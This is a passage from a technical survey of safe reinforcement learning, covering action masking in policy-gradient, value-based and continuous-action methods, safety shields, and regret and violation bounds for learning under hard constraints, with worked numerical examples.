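| Probability, no mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, no mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability, action 3 masked | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient, action 3 masked | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The last row is the true policy gradient of the masked policy $\pi'$, which the agent actually follows, even though the mask comes from outside the network. Huang and Ontañón argue that, in any given state, the mask either passes a logit through unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are a differentiable function of the network's weights, which is all the policy gradient theorem requires. The forbidden logit gets a gradient of zero because a constant has zero derivative.

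### Sampling with the mask and updating without it

A common mistake is to sample from $\pi'$ but compute the update from the unmasked $\pi$. If all three allowed actions return 1, the correct gradients average to zero. The mistaken ones average to (0.083, 0.083, −0.25, 0.083), so they keep lowering the logit of the masked action, which the agent never took.

The mistake also disrupts PPO, which compares each sampled action's new probability with its old one. PPO keeps each update small by removing the incentive to move this ratio outside a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. With the mistaken update, the band applies to a policy that the agent is not following. If the forbidden action's logit drops very low, the unmasked probability of each allowed action rises from 0.25 to 0.33. The ratio is then 1.33, although the agent behaves exactly as before. Recording the masked probability and comparing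 it with the unmasked one is worse. If 2 of 576 equally likely actions are allowed, the ratio is 1/288 before the policy has changed.

Huang and Ontañón call the first version naive masking. In their experiments, the policy changed far more from one PPO update to the next under naive masking than under any other method.

### Masks against penalties in a strategy game

The usual alternative to a mask is to let the agent try invalid actions and subtract a penalty from its reward. Huang and Ontañón compared the two in μRTS, a small real-time strategy game. The agent had to harvest resources and received a reward of 1 for each harvest and each delivery to base. An action consists of eight choices, including which square's unit to command and which square to attack. Usually only two units can take orders, so a randomly chosen square contains a valid unit one time in eight on a 4×4 map and about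 one time in 290 on a 24×24 map.

The mask covered only the choice of unit and of attack target, so the agent could still pick some other invalid options. Each setting had four training runs of 500,000 steps. The table gives the average return at the end of training and the share of training before the return reached 40. The penalty column shows the best of four penalties, from 0 to −1.

| Map | Mask: return | Mask: time to reach 40 | Best penalty: return | Naive mask: return | Naive mask: time to reach 40 | Mask removed after training: return |
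|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 8.7% | 40 | 59.6 | 11.7% | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 11.1% | 0.5 | 40 | 14.0% | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 11.5% | 1.0 | 40 | 30.6% | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 18.4% | 0.5 | 38.5 | 49.1% | 17.4 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map. Agents with a mask found their first reward within about 400 steps on every map, while agents with a penalty needed between 2,000 and 17,000. A penalty of −1 performed worst overall. On the three smaller maps it eliminated invalid choices of unit, but the agents earned almost nothing because they stopped exploring. Naive masking earned surprisingly high returns, and on the 4×4 map its agents even learned to cross the map for extra resources, but it became much slower as the map grew.

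An invalid action in μRTS just fails, so these results are about exploration, and they come from one easy task. The last column matters more for safety. When the mask was removed after training, the agent on the 16×16 map chose an invalid unit about 165 times per episode of at most 200 steps, so training with the mask had not taught it to avoid those choices. If the forbidden actions were dangerous, the mask would have to stay on after training.

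### Why training without a mask can fail

The proof that masking gives a correct gradient does not explain why training without a mask goes so badly. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) give one explanation in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. In a corridor that ends at a staircase, for example, the action "descend" works only on the stairs. Everywhere else it achieves nothing, so each update there lowers its logit. Because the network computes the logits for all states from shared features, the logit also falls at the staircase before the agent has reached it.

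Suppose each logit is a weighted sum of two features, with values (1, 0) in the corridor and (0.8, 0.6) at the staircase. If training in the corridor pushes the first weight for "descend" to −5, its logit at the staircase becomes −4. With 43 actions and all other logits at zero, the probability of descending there drops from 2.3% to 0.04%.

Zabounidis and colleagues prove a bound for policies of this kind. Let $s^*$ be a state that the agent has not visited, $a$ an action that is valid there but invalid in every visited state, and $n$ the number of actions. If all actions start out equally likely, then after $T$ updates

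$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}, \qquad K_T = \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} \eta\;\phi(s^*)\cdot \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[\pi_\tau(a \mid s)\,|A_\tau(s,a)|\,\phi(s)\bigr].$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\phi$ is the features, and $|A_\tau(s,a)|$ is how much worse the action is than the policy's average choice. The expectation is over visited states. The proof assumes that the invalid action is always worse than some valid one, that the features of $s^*$ overlap with those of the visited states, and that the features do not change during training.

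The bound is exponential in $K_T$, which need not grow steadily, although the paper describes the decay as exponential over training. Each term of the sum contains the action's probability in the visited states, and that probability falls too. In the simplest case, where all states have the same features and $|A_\tau|$ is constant, $K_T$ grows no faster than the logarithm of $T$, so the bound falls no faster than $1/T$. A $1/T$ decay is still enough to make a rare action very unlikely over millions of updates.

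Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, which rewards random behaviour and keeps the probability of every action above a floor. With a bonus weight of $\beta$, rewards of at most $r_{\max}$ and a discount factor of $\gamma$, the proven floor is $\exp(-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma)))$. For the common settings $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, and rewards up to 1, this is $e^{-10{,}000}$, too small to give any protection in practice. A larger bonus raises the floor but makes the agent act more randomly in every state.

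The experiments used Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, and a MiniHack task in which the agent must open doors. In Craftax without a mask, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for over 100 million frames. With a mask, it was between about 0.5 and 1. The unmasked agents eventually recovered. With the largest network, their final return was 43.9, compared with 45.6 with a mask, so suppression mostly delayed their learning.

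### Learning the mask as well as the policy

Masking avoids suppression but gives the network no reason to learn when an action is valid. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore add feasibility classification, in which a small output for each action learns to predict whether it is valid, using the true mask as the target and training alongside the policy. The training loss gives most weight to mistakes that would change the policy most. After training, the agent can mask with its own predictions if the true mask is not available. The table gives the average return in Craftax over four runs.

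| Network | No mask in training | Mask in training and use | Mask in training only | Classifier, true mask in use | Classifier, predicted mask in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 26.9 | 30.4 | −0.9 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | −0.9 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Hybrid with attention | 43.9 | 45.6 | −0.9 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

Agents trained with an ordinary mask collapsed completely when it was removed. Using a predicted mask prevented this, but the result was about the same as training with no mask. The predictions were 99% accurate, which is good enough for a game where most invalid actions do nothing, but not for a constraint that must hold at every step, because wrongly predicting that a single action is valid can cause an accident.

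Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, also object that a masked agent stays dependent on its mask. When they schedule jobs on factory machines, they use a mask to override the action probabilities if a machine breaks down, because that information comes from outside. For the fixed scheduling rules, they test a method that teaches the policy by pushing down the logits of invalid actions. This kind of update causes suppression, so it carries a risk for actions that are rarely valid.

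### Masks in algorithms that learn action values

Value-based algorithms such as DQN estimate the return $Q(s,a)$ of each action instead of outputting probabilities, so the mask restricts the choice of the best action to allowed ones, as *No Prior Mask* (2023) sets out. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the training target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, needs the same restriction. Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the best allowed next action is worth 5. If the network rates a forbidden action at 9, the target is 9.1 without the restriction and 5.5 with it. The agent never tries the forbidden action, so experience would never correct the estimate of 9.

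Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns from stored experience and adjusts its entropy bonus to keep the policy's entropy (its randomness) at a target. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Learning to Dispatch for Job Shop Scheduling* (2024) adapts a version of SAC for discrete actions to masks. Forbidden actions get probability zero in the updates, and the entropy target also has to depend on how many actions are allowed. The highest possible entropy is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ with ten allowed actions and $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$ with two. With a fixed target of 1.5, SAC would keep raising the bonus in states with two allowed actions and never reach the target.

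### Masking continuous actions

A robot's motor command is a number from a range, so there is no list of logits to mask. The policy is usually a normal distribution over actions. In 2024, Stolz and colleagues proposed three masks for continuous actions like these. Their ray mask, described earlier, shrinks the whole range towards the centre of the allowed set. This changes the probability density by a factor that does not depend on the network's weights, so the gradient of the log-probability stays the same and PPO needs no new gradient.

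With the generator mask, the network chooses a point $z$ in a cube, with every component between −1 and 1, and the mask maps it linearly into the allowed set, $a = c + Gz$. If the car may only choose accelerations from −5 to 0 m/s², then $c = -2.5$ and $G = 2.5$, and an output of 0.6 becomes −1. Complicated sets need more inputs than the action has components, so different outputs can lead to the same action, and the gradient then differs from the unmasked one. In the goal-and-obstacle task, the generator mask had a return of +19, against −20 for the ray mask. On the walking robot, where it needed 36 inputs for six joints, its return was lower than the ray mask's, 1,444 against 1,942, with wide variation between runs.

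The third mask, the distributional mask, is the closest counterpart of logit masking. It cuts off the bell curve outside the allowed set and rescales the rest by $Z$, the probability that the original curve gives to that set. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi'(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s) - \nabla_\theta \log Z(s).$$

Stolz and colleagues left out the last term because it was too hard to compute, and this amounts to naive masking. In the car example, suppose the bell curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the allowed accelerations are again −5 to 0. The cut-off curve then has an average of about −0.8. If the agent samples −0.5 and gets a good result, the bell curve's mean should rise, because −0.5 is gentler braking than average. The correct gradient is $-0.5 - (-0.8) = +0.3$. Without the last term it is −0.5, so the car learns to brake harder.

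Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, report that leaving out this term severely degrades performance. They estimate $Z$ from two boxes, the largest that fits inside the allowed set and the smallest that contains it. For a box, $Z$ is a product of one-dimensional probabilities, each of which has a formula. With two action components, the estimate is three quarters of the inner box's value plus one quarter of the outer box's. The inner box gets more weight as the number of components grows, because the allowed set usually fills a smaller share of the outer box.

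Unlike the ray mask, several boxes together can also cover a set with separate parts, such as the actions that pass an obstacle on the left or the right. But the number of boxes needed grows exponentially with the number of action components.

The same work addresses the slow sampling that had ruled out the distributional mask on the walking robot. The agent draws up to a fixed number of actions from the original bell curve and keeps the first allowed one. If none is allowed, it switches to the random walk inside the set. Both steps are now differentiable, so the mask also works with SAC, which needs gradients through the sampled action. The more accurate estimates improved performance significantly on three benchmarks. Errors in $Z$ affect only learning, because every sampled action still comes from the allowed set.

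### Restricting the policy's support

*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) requires a policy to give positive probability only to actions in a known safe set. The system learns from both recorded data and new experience. A learner proposes actions without restriction, and a component called the guardian replaces each unsafe proposal with the nearest safe action. To update its value estimates, the system uses the learner's policy renormalised over the safe actions, as in masking.

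Value updates that consider only safe next actions are provably a contraction, so exact updates converge to the best value achievable with safe actions. On Atari-100k, a benchmark of 26 video games with little training time, the system had a mean normalised score of 3.02, 45% above earlier methods that combine recorded and new data.

The value update does not quite match the agent's behaviour. Suppose the learner gives probability 0.5 to a forbidden action and 0.25 each to safe actions A and B, and the guardian replaces the forbidden action with A. The agent then takes A 75% of the time, but the value update assumes 50%. If A is worth 0 and B is worth 4, the update uses a value of 2, while the agent's behaviour is worth 1. A mask at execution would remove this mismatch and the need to define the "nearest" joystick command, which has no obvious meaning in an Atari game.

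### Rules and preferences

A mask can encode a rule that is known exactly, such as that a train may not enter an occupied track, or an expert's opinion about which actions are sensible. Both affect the learning algorithm in the same way, and designers sometimes combine them in one mask. For example, the mask in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) blocks unsafe signal phases as well as phases that are merely undesired. An opinion can rule out the best permitted action, whereas a correct rule removes only actions the agent must not take.

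In *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested expert masks on three business problems. In the first, a car factory reorders cars in a buffer to reduce colour changes in the paint shop. Two of the masks enforced moves that are provably optimal whenever they are possible, such as retrieving a car of the current colour. With the largest buffer, the full set of masks halved colour changes compared with no mask.

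The results were different for the inventory problem, in which a shop decides how much to order while demand varies, and pays for stock it holds and sales it loses. The masks came from a standard rule that orders enough to bring stock plus pending orders up to a fixed level. One mask allowed orders within 10 units of the rule's order, and the other allowed any order at least as large as the rule's. The table gives the average cost (lower is better).

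| Cost of a lost sale | Delivery time | No mask | Within 10 units of the rule | At least the rule's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.20 |
| 1 | Random | 3.27 | 3.56 | 3.79 |
| 4 | Fixed | 5.33 | 5.06 | 5.16 |
| 4 | Random | 8.31 | 7.93 | 8.11 |

The rule is close to optimal when lost sales are expensive, and in that case the masks improved results by up to about 5%. When a lost sale costs no more than holding one unit, letting the stock run down can be cheaper. The second mask requires an order whenever stock and pending orders total less than 18, and it raised the cost by up to 16%.

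A mask that encodes an opinion can also rule out the safe action. In the third problem, a company may switch off its air conditioning at most three times a day to keep its power use below 1.24. Without a mask, the agent never succeeded. A mask that allowed switching off only when the forecast was at least 1.20 raised the success rate to 100% with perfect forecasts and to 61% when the forecast error had a standard deviation of 0.2. With that error, a true load of 1.30 produces a forecast below 1.20 about 31% of the time, and the mask then forbids the only action that would keep the load under the limit.

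Some masks are learned from data rather than written by hand. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation*, remove actions that seem to have little effect. They measure an action's effect by how much the next state differs from the one a comparison policy's usual behaviour would produce. This can speed up exploration, but it is a poor basis for safety. If the comparison policy brakes 99% of the time near a wall, braking there has a measured effect close to zero, so the mask could remove it.

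### Masks that leave no action

Two masks can together rule out every action, even if each alone leaves some. In the paint shop, one mask allows the agent only to retrieve a matching car, and another allows it only to store one. When both apply, no action is left. Stappert and colleagues avoid this by ranking the masks and applying the second only where the first has no effect.

A mask that checks only the next step can also leave the agent with no allowed action. For the car approaching the wall at 12 m/s, such a mask allowed actions for several steps and then rejected all of them, including full braking. To ensure that some action always remains, a mask needs persistent feasibility. Krasowski and colleagues build this into their definition of a verified action. They add that the check must be fast and must verify enough actions, because an agent with only one or two choices per state has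 little to learn from.

The inventory mask that allows orders within 10 units of the rule happens to have this property. With a target level of 18, it forbids every order, including zero, once stock and pending orders total more than 28. But it also never allows an order that would push the total above 28, so a shop that starts at or below 28 always has an allowed order.

An empty mask, which allows no actions, can go unnoticed in software. If masking sets every logit to minus infinity, the softmax divides zero by zero and the program usually fails with an error. If masking sets every logit to $-10^8$, the softmax gives all the forbidden actions the same probability, and the agent picks one at random without any warning. A program that masks with a large negative number should therefore check for an empty mask first and have a backup action ready.

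## Can the constraint hold while the agent is still learning?

A correct action mask keeps the agent safe from its first step, but someone has to know beforehand which actions to forbid. An agent that must learn this by trial and error cannot rule out an accident unless it starts with some other knowledge of its environment.

### Why zero violation needs prior knowledge

Suppose two environments look identical at the start. In one, action A is fatal and action B is harmless, and in the other the reverse is true. The agent cannot tell them apart, so it takes A with the same probability $p$ in both. It fails with probability $p$ in the environment where A is fatal and $1-p$ in the other. These add up to 1, so in at least one environment the agent fails with probability one half or more.

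A better algorithm does not help, because the agent has not observed anything yet. Having more actions can make failure more likely. If only one of ten actions is harmless and the agent does not know which, then for at least one of the ten possibilities it fails with probability 0.9 or more. An action such as "do nothing" helps only if the agent knows it is safe, which it is not for a car approaching a wall.

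For the agent to be certain of meeting the constraint from the start, every state it enters must therefore have an action that is safe in every environment the agent considers possible. To learn anything beyond these actions, the agent also needs some link between the steps it has taken and those it has not, such as a limit on how quickly danger can increase.

### What different kinds of knowledge buy

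Suppose the braking car does not know exactly how strong its brakes are, but the manufacturer guarantees at least 4 m/s². At 10 metres from the wall, the car can safely drive at up to 8.9 m/s. Each time it brakes, it measures its deceleration. If the measurements raise the guaranteed minimum to 4.8 m/s², the limit rises to 9.8 m/s, close to the true limit of 10 m/s. The car never risks a crash while it learns, but it drives more slowly than necessary.

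This guarantee holds with probability one only if the minimum is certain. If the measurements have unbounded noise, the new minimum is only very likely to be right, so the constraint holds with high probability rather than almost surely. Most methods that learn from noisy data have this limitation.

| What the agent has at the start | How it uses it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A model with a bound on its error | Allows only actions that are safe in the worst case | A loose bound makes the agent very cautious |
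| A simulator | Tries each action there first | The simulator may not match the real system |
| A safe policy and smooth dynamics | Starts from the policy and moves outwards in small steps | It may never reach some safe regions |
| A backup controller and a region where it works | Allows an action only if the controller could still recover | It cannot go where the controller cannot recover |

RL-CBF, the barrier filter with partly learned dynamics, belongs in the first row, and the implicit safe set algorithm in the second. Zhao and colleagues also list narrower assumptions, such as a cost that is linear in the action. A model can also support weaker guarantees. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) assumes known safety dynamics and limits only the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

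### Expanding from a known safe set

Some methods start with a policy known to be safe and extend it only where the data confirm that the extension is safe. Well-known examples are Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017), Wachi and colleagues (2018), and Wachi and Sui (2020), which use Gaussian processes and have the agent plan for the pessimistic end of each prediction's error bar. In Zhao and colleagues' classification, the agent in the first method knows the constraint and learns how the system moves, while the other two methods learn the constraint.

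For example, suppose a rover drives along a line, and its safety margin can change by at most 1 per metre. Measurements at the start show a margin of at least 2. Every position within 2 metres must then have a margin of zero or more, so the rover can drive to the 2-metre mark. If it measures a margin of at least 1.5 there, it can go on to 3.5 metres. The safe set grows with each measurement until no new position is guaranteed a margin of zero or more.

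The rover may never reach some safe regions, for three reasons:

- **Gaps.** If the ground is unsafe between 5 and 6 metres, the rover stops before 5 metres and never explores the far side, even if the highest reward is there.
- **Thin margins.** If the margin is 0.1 somewhere but the measurements are accurate only to 0.2, the rover cannot confirm that the place is safe. Repeated measurements can shrink the error, but this takes time.
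- **One-way moves.** If the rover must always be able to return to ground it has already confirmed, it will not enter a hollow it cannot climb out of, even if it could stay there safely forever.

The agent can therefore at best learn the best policy inside the region it can confirm is safe, which may earn much less reward than the best safe policy. Safety also depends on the smoothness assumption. If the margin can really fall by 2 per metre, the rover could already be in danger at the 2-metre mark. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this approach needs less prior knowledge than a barrier function but explores more cautiously.

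### A shield that learns its own model

A backup controller allows the agent to leave its known safe region as long as it can get back. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, apply this to systems whose dynamics the agent has to learn. They assume a simple backup controller and a home region in which it can keep the system forever despite disturbances. Before each action, the shield does the following:

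1. It predicts the state after the proposed action. The prediction is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability.
2. It predicts the next $N$ steps under the backup controller, and updates the ellipsoid's size as the uncertainty changes.
3. It allows the action if every ellipsoid contains only safe states and the last one lies inside the home region. Otherwise the backup controller acts for this step.

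The agent starts in the home region. After any action the shield allows, the backup controller can very probably still return the system to that region. If the shield rejects the next action, the controller does so. Each check may be wrong with a small probability, and these probabilities add up over an episode. If the probability is at most one in 10,000 per step, an episode of 1,000 steps is safe with probability at least 0.90.

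The ellipsoids come from formulas, which take far less computation than simulation. Checking one action by simulation would take about 46,000 recoveries to be 99% confident that the failure probability is below one in 10,000. The policy trains without the shield on short simulated runs in the learned model, so its riskiest experiments do not happen on the real system.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. At the end of training, its measured safety probability was 1.000 on all ten. The table compares the shield with CPO, Lagrangian PPO and DMPS. DMPS is a shield that knows the exact dynamics, and it ran without noise or disturbances. Its safety probability was also 1.000 throughout.

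| Task | New shield: return | DMPS: return | CPO: return | CPO: safety | Lagrangian PPO: return | Lagrangian PPO: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, target speed | 30.7 | 65.1 | 152.0 | 0.980 | 171.0 | 0.811 |
| Car climbing a hill | 91.3 | 81.2 | −30.4 | 0.995 | 73.2 | 0.884 |
| Harder obstacle course | 22.9 | 20.2 | 15.3 | 0.939 | 34.2 | 0.000 |
| Road with a speed limit | 23.0 | 22.8 | 22.9 | 0.974 | 22.9 | 0.000 |
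| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 0.976 | 624 | 0.000 |

The safety figures describe the end of training. Goodall and Belardinelli report temporary violations early on, when the learned model's error bars were not yet accurate, and their proof assumes accurate error bars. The algorithm also starts with random experience, which has to come from a safe source or from unprotected exploration. The impossibility argument therefore still applies to the shield, because its guarantee begins only once the agent has learned enough about the dynamics.

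The hopping robot's result depended heavily on the backup controller. The shield intervened at every step, so the robot earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright but did not learn to hop. The designers also needed the simulator's dynamics to build the controller for this robot. They describe finding a large enough home region for complex systems as an open problem.

### What strictness costs in theory

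Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, point out that the Gaussian-process methods lack bounds on how much reward the agent loses while it learns. Theorists measure this loss by the regret, the difference between the expected return of the best safe policy and that of the agent's policies, summed over all episodes. If the regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes $K$, the average loss per episode tends to zero.

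Amani and colleagues assume that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. In every state, the agent knows one safe action and its cost, which is below the per-step limit. The agent estimates the weights from noisy observations and takes only actions whose highest plausible cost is within the limit. With high probability, it never takes an unsafe action.

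A known safe action is not enough if the other actions are unrelated to it. Suppose the safe action costs 0 and the limit is 0.5. Another action earns more and costs 0.2, but the agent knows only that its cost is between 0 and 1. The agent can never risk trying this action, so it never learns that the action is safe. Amani and colleagues therefore assume that the agent can also choose any mixture of the two. An even mixture costs at most 0.5, so it is safe to try. If it turns out to cost 0.1, the agent can work out that the new action costs 0.2. If the known action cost 0.4 instead, the agent could only try mixtures with at most one sixth of the new action, and would learn more slowly.

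The regret bound includes this effect. It grows in proportion to $\kappa\sqrt{m^3H^4K}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode and

$$\kappa = \frac{2H}{w - c_0} + 1.$$

The algorithm encourages exploration by adding a bonus, multiplied by $\kappa$, to its reward estimates. The bonus has to be larger under a constraint because the best action may not yet be among those the agent is allowed to take. With 10 steps and a limit of 0.5, $\kappa$ is 41 if the known action has cost 0 and 201 if it has cost 0.4. Without the constraint, the factor would be 1.

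If the agent does not know $c_0$, it first repeats the safe action to estimate the gap $w - c_0$. This takes at least $16\ln K/(w-c_0)^2$ rounds. For $K = 10{,}000$ episodes and a gap of 0.5, that is about 590 rounds. For a gap of 0.1, it is about 14,700, more than the number of episodes.

In simulations with 10,000 episodes of three steps, Amani and colleagues' algorithm never violated the constraint. An unconstrained algorithm that subtracted a penalty for cost sometimes did, and raising the penalty reduced both the violations and the reward. A variant of the safe algorithm for randomised policies does not need the in-between actions. But it limits only the expected cost of each step, so with a limit of 0.5 it could, half of the time, take an action with a cost of 1.

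Amani and colleagues assume that every state has a safe action, so their agent can never enter a doomed state. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) drops this assumption. Its agent works backwards from the last step to cautiously estimate each state's safe actions, and chooses only from those. With high probability, it meets the constraint at every step of every episode. It must know one safe route through the whole episode and which next states each action can lead to, though not their probabilities.

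Shi and colleagues argue that this second piece of knowledge is also necessary. Suppose the best action either never leads to a doomed state or leads to one with probability 1%. An agent that avoids the action loses reward in every episode if the action is harmless, but an agent that takes it 100 times has a 63% chance of reaching the doomed state if the risk is 1%.

Their regret bound is proportional to $H^3\sqrt{m^3K}/\Delta$, apart from logarithmic factors. The margin $\Delta$ is the limit, minus the highest cost on the known safe route, minus a bound on how much the cost can vary between the possible results of one action. With a limit of 0.5, a route that costs up to 0.2 and a variation of 0.3, $\Delta$ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes that rewards and transitions change smoothly with the features.

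Shi and colleagues also prove that any safe algorithm can have a regret of at least $H/(24\Delta^2)$. For 10 steps and a margin of 0.01, this is about 4,170, which equals the highest possible total reward from 417 episodes. A small margin can therefore increase regret for any safe algorithm. In their own algorithm's regret bound, a factor that depends on the margin multiplies $\sqrt{K}$, but the lower bound does not show that this is necessary. A better algorithm might have a regret from the margin that does not grow with $K$.

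### Limiting violations without preventing them

An agent with no known safe policy can still limit its total constraint violation. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) measures this total by adding up the amount by which each step's cost exceeds the limit, so steps below the limit do not compensate for steps above it. The paper assumes only that some safe policy exists from the starting state.

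Their algorithm reverses Amani and Shi's cautious approach. It treats every action as safe until the action's lowest plausible cost exceeds the limit or, as in Castellano and colleagues' table, the action leads to a state where the algorithm has already excluded every action. With high probability, the algorithm never excludes a safe action.

The agent may have to repeat an unsafe action many times before the algorithm excludes it. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, 10,000 episodes and a 1% chance that the guarantees fail, excluding an action takes about 200 tries if its cost is 0.5 above the limit, and about 5,200 if it is 0.1 above. Summed over those tries, the cost above the limit is about 100 in the first case and 520 in the second.

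With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the total violation grows in proportion to $H\sqrt{SAK}$. If every unsafe cost exceeds the limit by at least a fixed amount, it grows only as a power of $\log K$. The table compares the guarantees, leaving out logarithmic factors and terms that do not grow with $K$.

| Work | What the agent knows | Violations while learning | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amani and colleagues | A safe action in every state, and its cost | None, with high probability | $\kappa\sqrt{m^3H^4K}$ |
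| Shi and colleagues | One safe route and its costs, and all possible next states | None, with high probability | $H^3\sqrt{m^3K}/\Delta$ |
| Zuo and colleagues | That some safe policy exists | Total excess of $H\sqrt{SAK}$ | $S\sqrt{AH^3K}$ at worst |

Zuo and colleagues also show that a constraint can make learning easier. If the constraint rules out the actions with random results, the returns of safe policies vary less, and the agent needs less data to compare them. If those returns do not vary at all, the regret grows only as a power of $\log K$. The agent still has to find out which actions are unsafe, which is hard when the danger is rare. By their measure, excluding an action whose cost is 0.5 above the limit has a difficulty of $1/0.5^2 = 4$. If a harmless-looking action leads with probability 1% to a state where that unsafe action is the only one available, excluding the harmless-looking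 action has a difficulty of 400.

This constraint limits the average cost of an action in a given state. An action that costs 1 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise has an average cost of 0.4, so it counts as safe under a limit of 0.5. An agent could therefore always meet this constraint and still violate a state-wise one.

### Two meanings of "hard constraint"

Many papers on regret use "hard constraint" or "zero violation" to mean that every policy must meet an expected-cost constraint during training. This is much weaker than a limit on every step, because single episodes and steps can still exceed the limit.

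*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) shows how far a "hard" constraint on expected cost can be from one that holds with probability one. The agent knows one policy that is strictly within the limit and tries others that may exceed it. At the start of each episode, it chooses at random between the known policy and a new one. Suppose the limit is 10, the known policy has an expected cost of 5, and the new one may have an expected cost of up to 15. If the agent chooses each with probability one half, the expected cost is at most 10 and the constraint holds, even though the agent follows the riskier policy from start to finish in half of the episodes.

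Enforcing even this weaker constraint increases regret. Let $\xi_0$ be the known policy's margin below the limit and $\xi$ the largest margin any policy has. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm first finds a policy with a margin of at least $\xi/2$, then uses it in place of the known one. Its regret grows as $\sqrt{K}/\xi + 1/(\xi_0\xi)$, and they prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this dependence except in logarithmic factors. With $\xi_0 = 0.1$, $\xi = 1$ and 10,000 episodes, the expression equals 110. An algorithm that kept relying on the original policy would have a bound of $\sqrt{K}/\xi_0 = 1{,}000$.

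A "stepwise" safety constraint can also limit only the expected cost at a given time step. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee zero violation of such a constraint throughout learning, but the expectation averages over all the states the agent might be in at that time, so the constraint still allows occasional crashes. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) also uses an expectation, defining zero hard violation through expected episode cost, and it needs a known safe policy to start from.

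In *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026), "hard" means only that an episode with expected cost below the limit cannot offset one above it. If the policies in two episodes have expected costs of 12 and 8 and the limit is 10, the ordinary violation is 0 and the hard violation is 2. The paper's bound on the hard violation grows as $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes and does not require a policy strictly inside the limit, so it also covers a limit of zero. In that case, the hard violation is the total expected cost over all episodes. If every unsafe step costs 1, the bound means that unsafe steps become rarer as the agent learns, but it does not guarantee that they stop.

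## How much reward is lost, and when is the problem unsolvable?

Even after training, a policy that always meets its constraint may earn less than one that meets it only on average. Papers often call the whole difference the cost of safety, but it has three separate causes. Four expected returns tell them apart:

- $J_{\text{avg}}$ is the return of the best policy under an expected-cost constraint.
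- $J_{\text{safe}}$ is the return of the best policy that meets the same limit with probability one.
- $J_{\text{filter}}$ is the most that any policy can earn through a particular safety filter.
- $J_{\text{trained}}$ is what the trained policy earns through that filter.

If the filter does enforce the constraint, each return is at most as large as the one before it, and the total loss splits into three parts:

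$$J_{\text{avg}} - J_{\text{trained}} = \underbrace{(J_{\text{avg}} - J_{\text{safe}})}_{\text{strictness loss}} + \underbrace{(J_{\text{safe}} - J_{\text{filter}})}_{\text{filter loss}} + \underbrace{(J_{\text{filter}} - J_{\text{trained}})}_{\text{learning loss}}.$$

The strictness loss comes from the requirement itself, so no filter or algorithm can recover it. It was 0.5 in the one-decision example, where the best returns were 5.5 and 5, and McMahan and Zhu show that it has no upper bound in general. In a Safety Gym test, Sootla and colleagues set the budget to the average cost of an agent trained without any constraint. An average limit therefore excluded almost nothing, while the almost-sure limit ruled out every episode that cost more than the average. They remark that the almost-sure criterion can be too restrictive for some applications.

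The filter loss is the reward lost when a filter forbids safe actions. The learning loss is the reward that training fails to find, for example because of action aliasing.

### The theorem about perfect filters

Many researchers assume that a safety filter must cost reward. Oh and colleagues prove that one kind of filter does not. They call a filter $\phi$ perfect if it meets two conditions in every state $s$ of the feasible set:

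1. Whatever action $a$ the policy proposes, the corrected action $\phi(s,a)$ is in the safe action set.
2. If $a$ is already in the safe action set, the filter leaves it alone.

Such a filter intervenes only when an action could take the agent out of the feasible set. The theorem has four main premises:

- The feasible set is not empty.
- Every training episode starts inside it.
- The dynamics and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
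- A perfect filter exists, and it does not change over time either.

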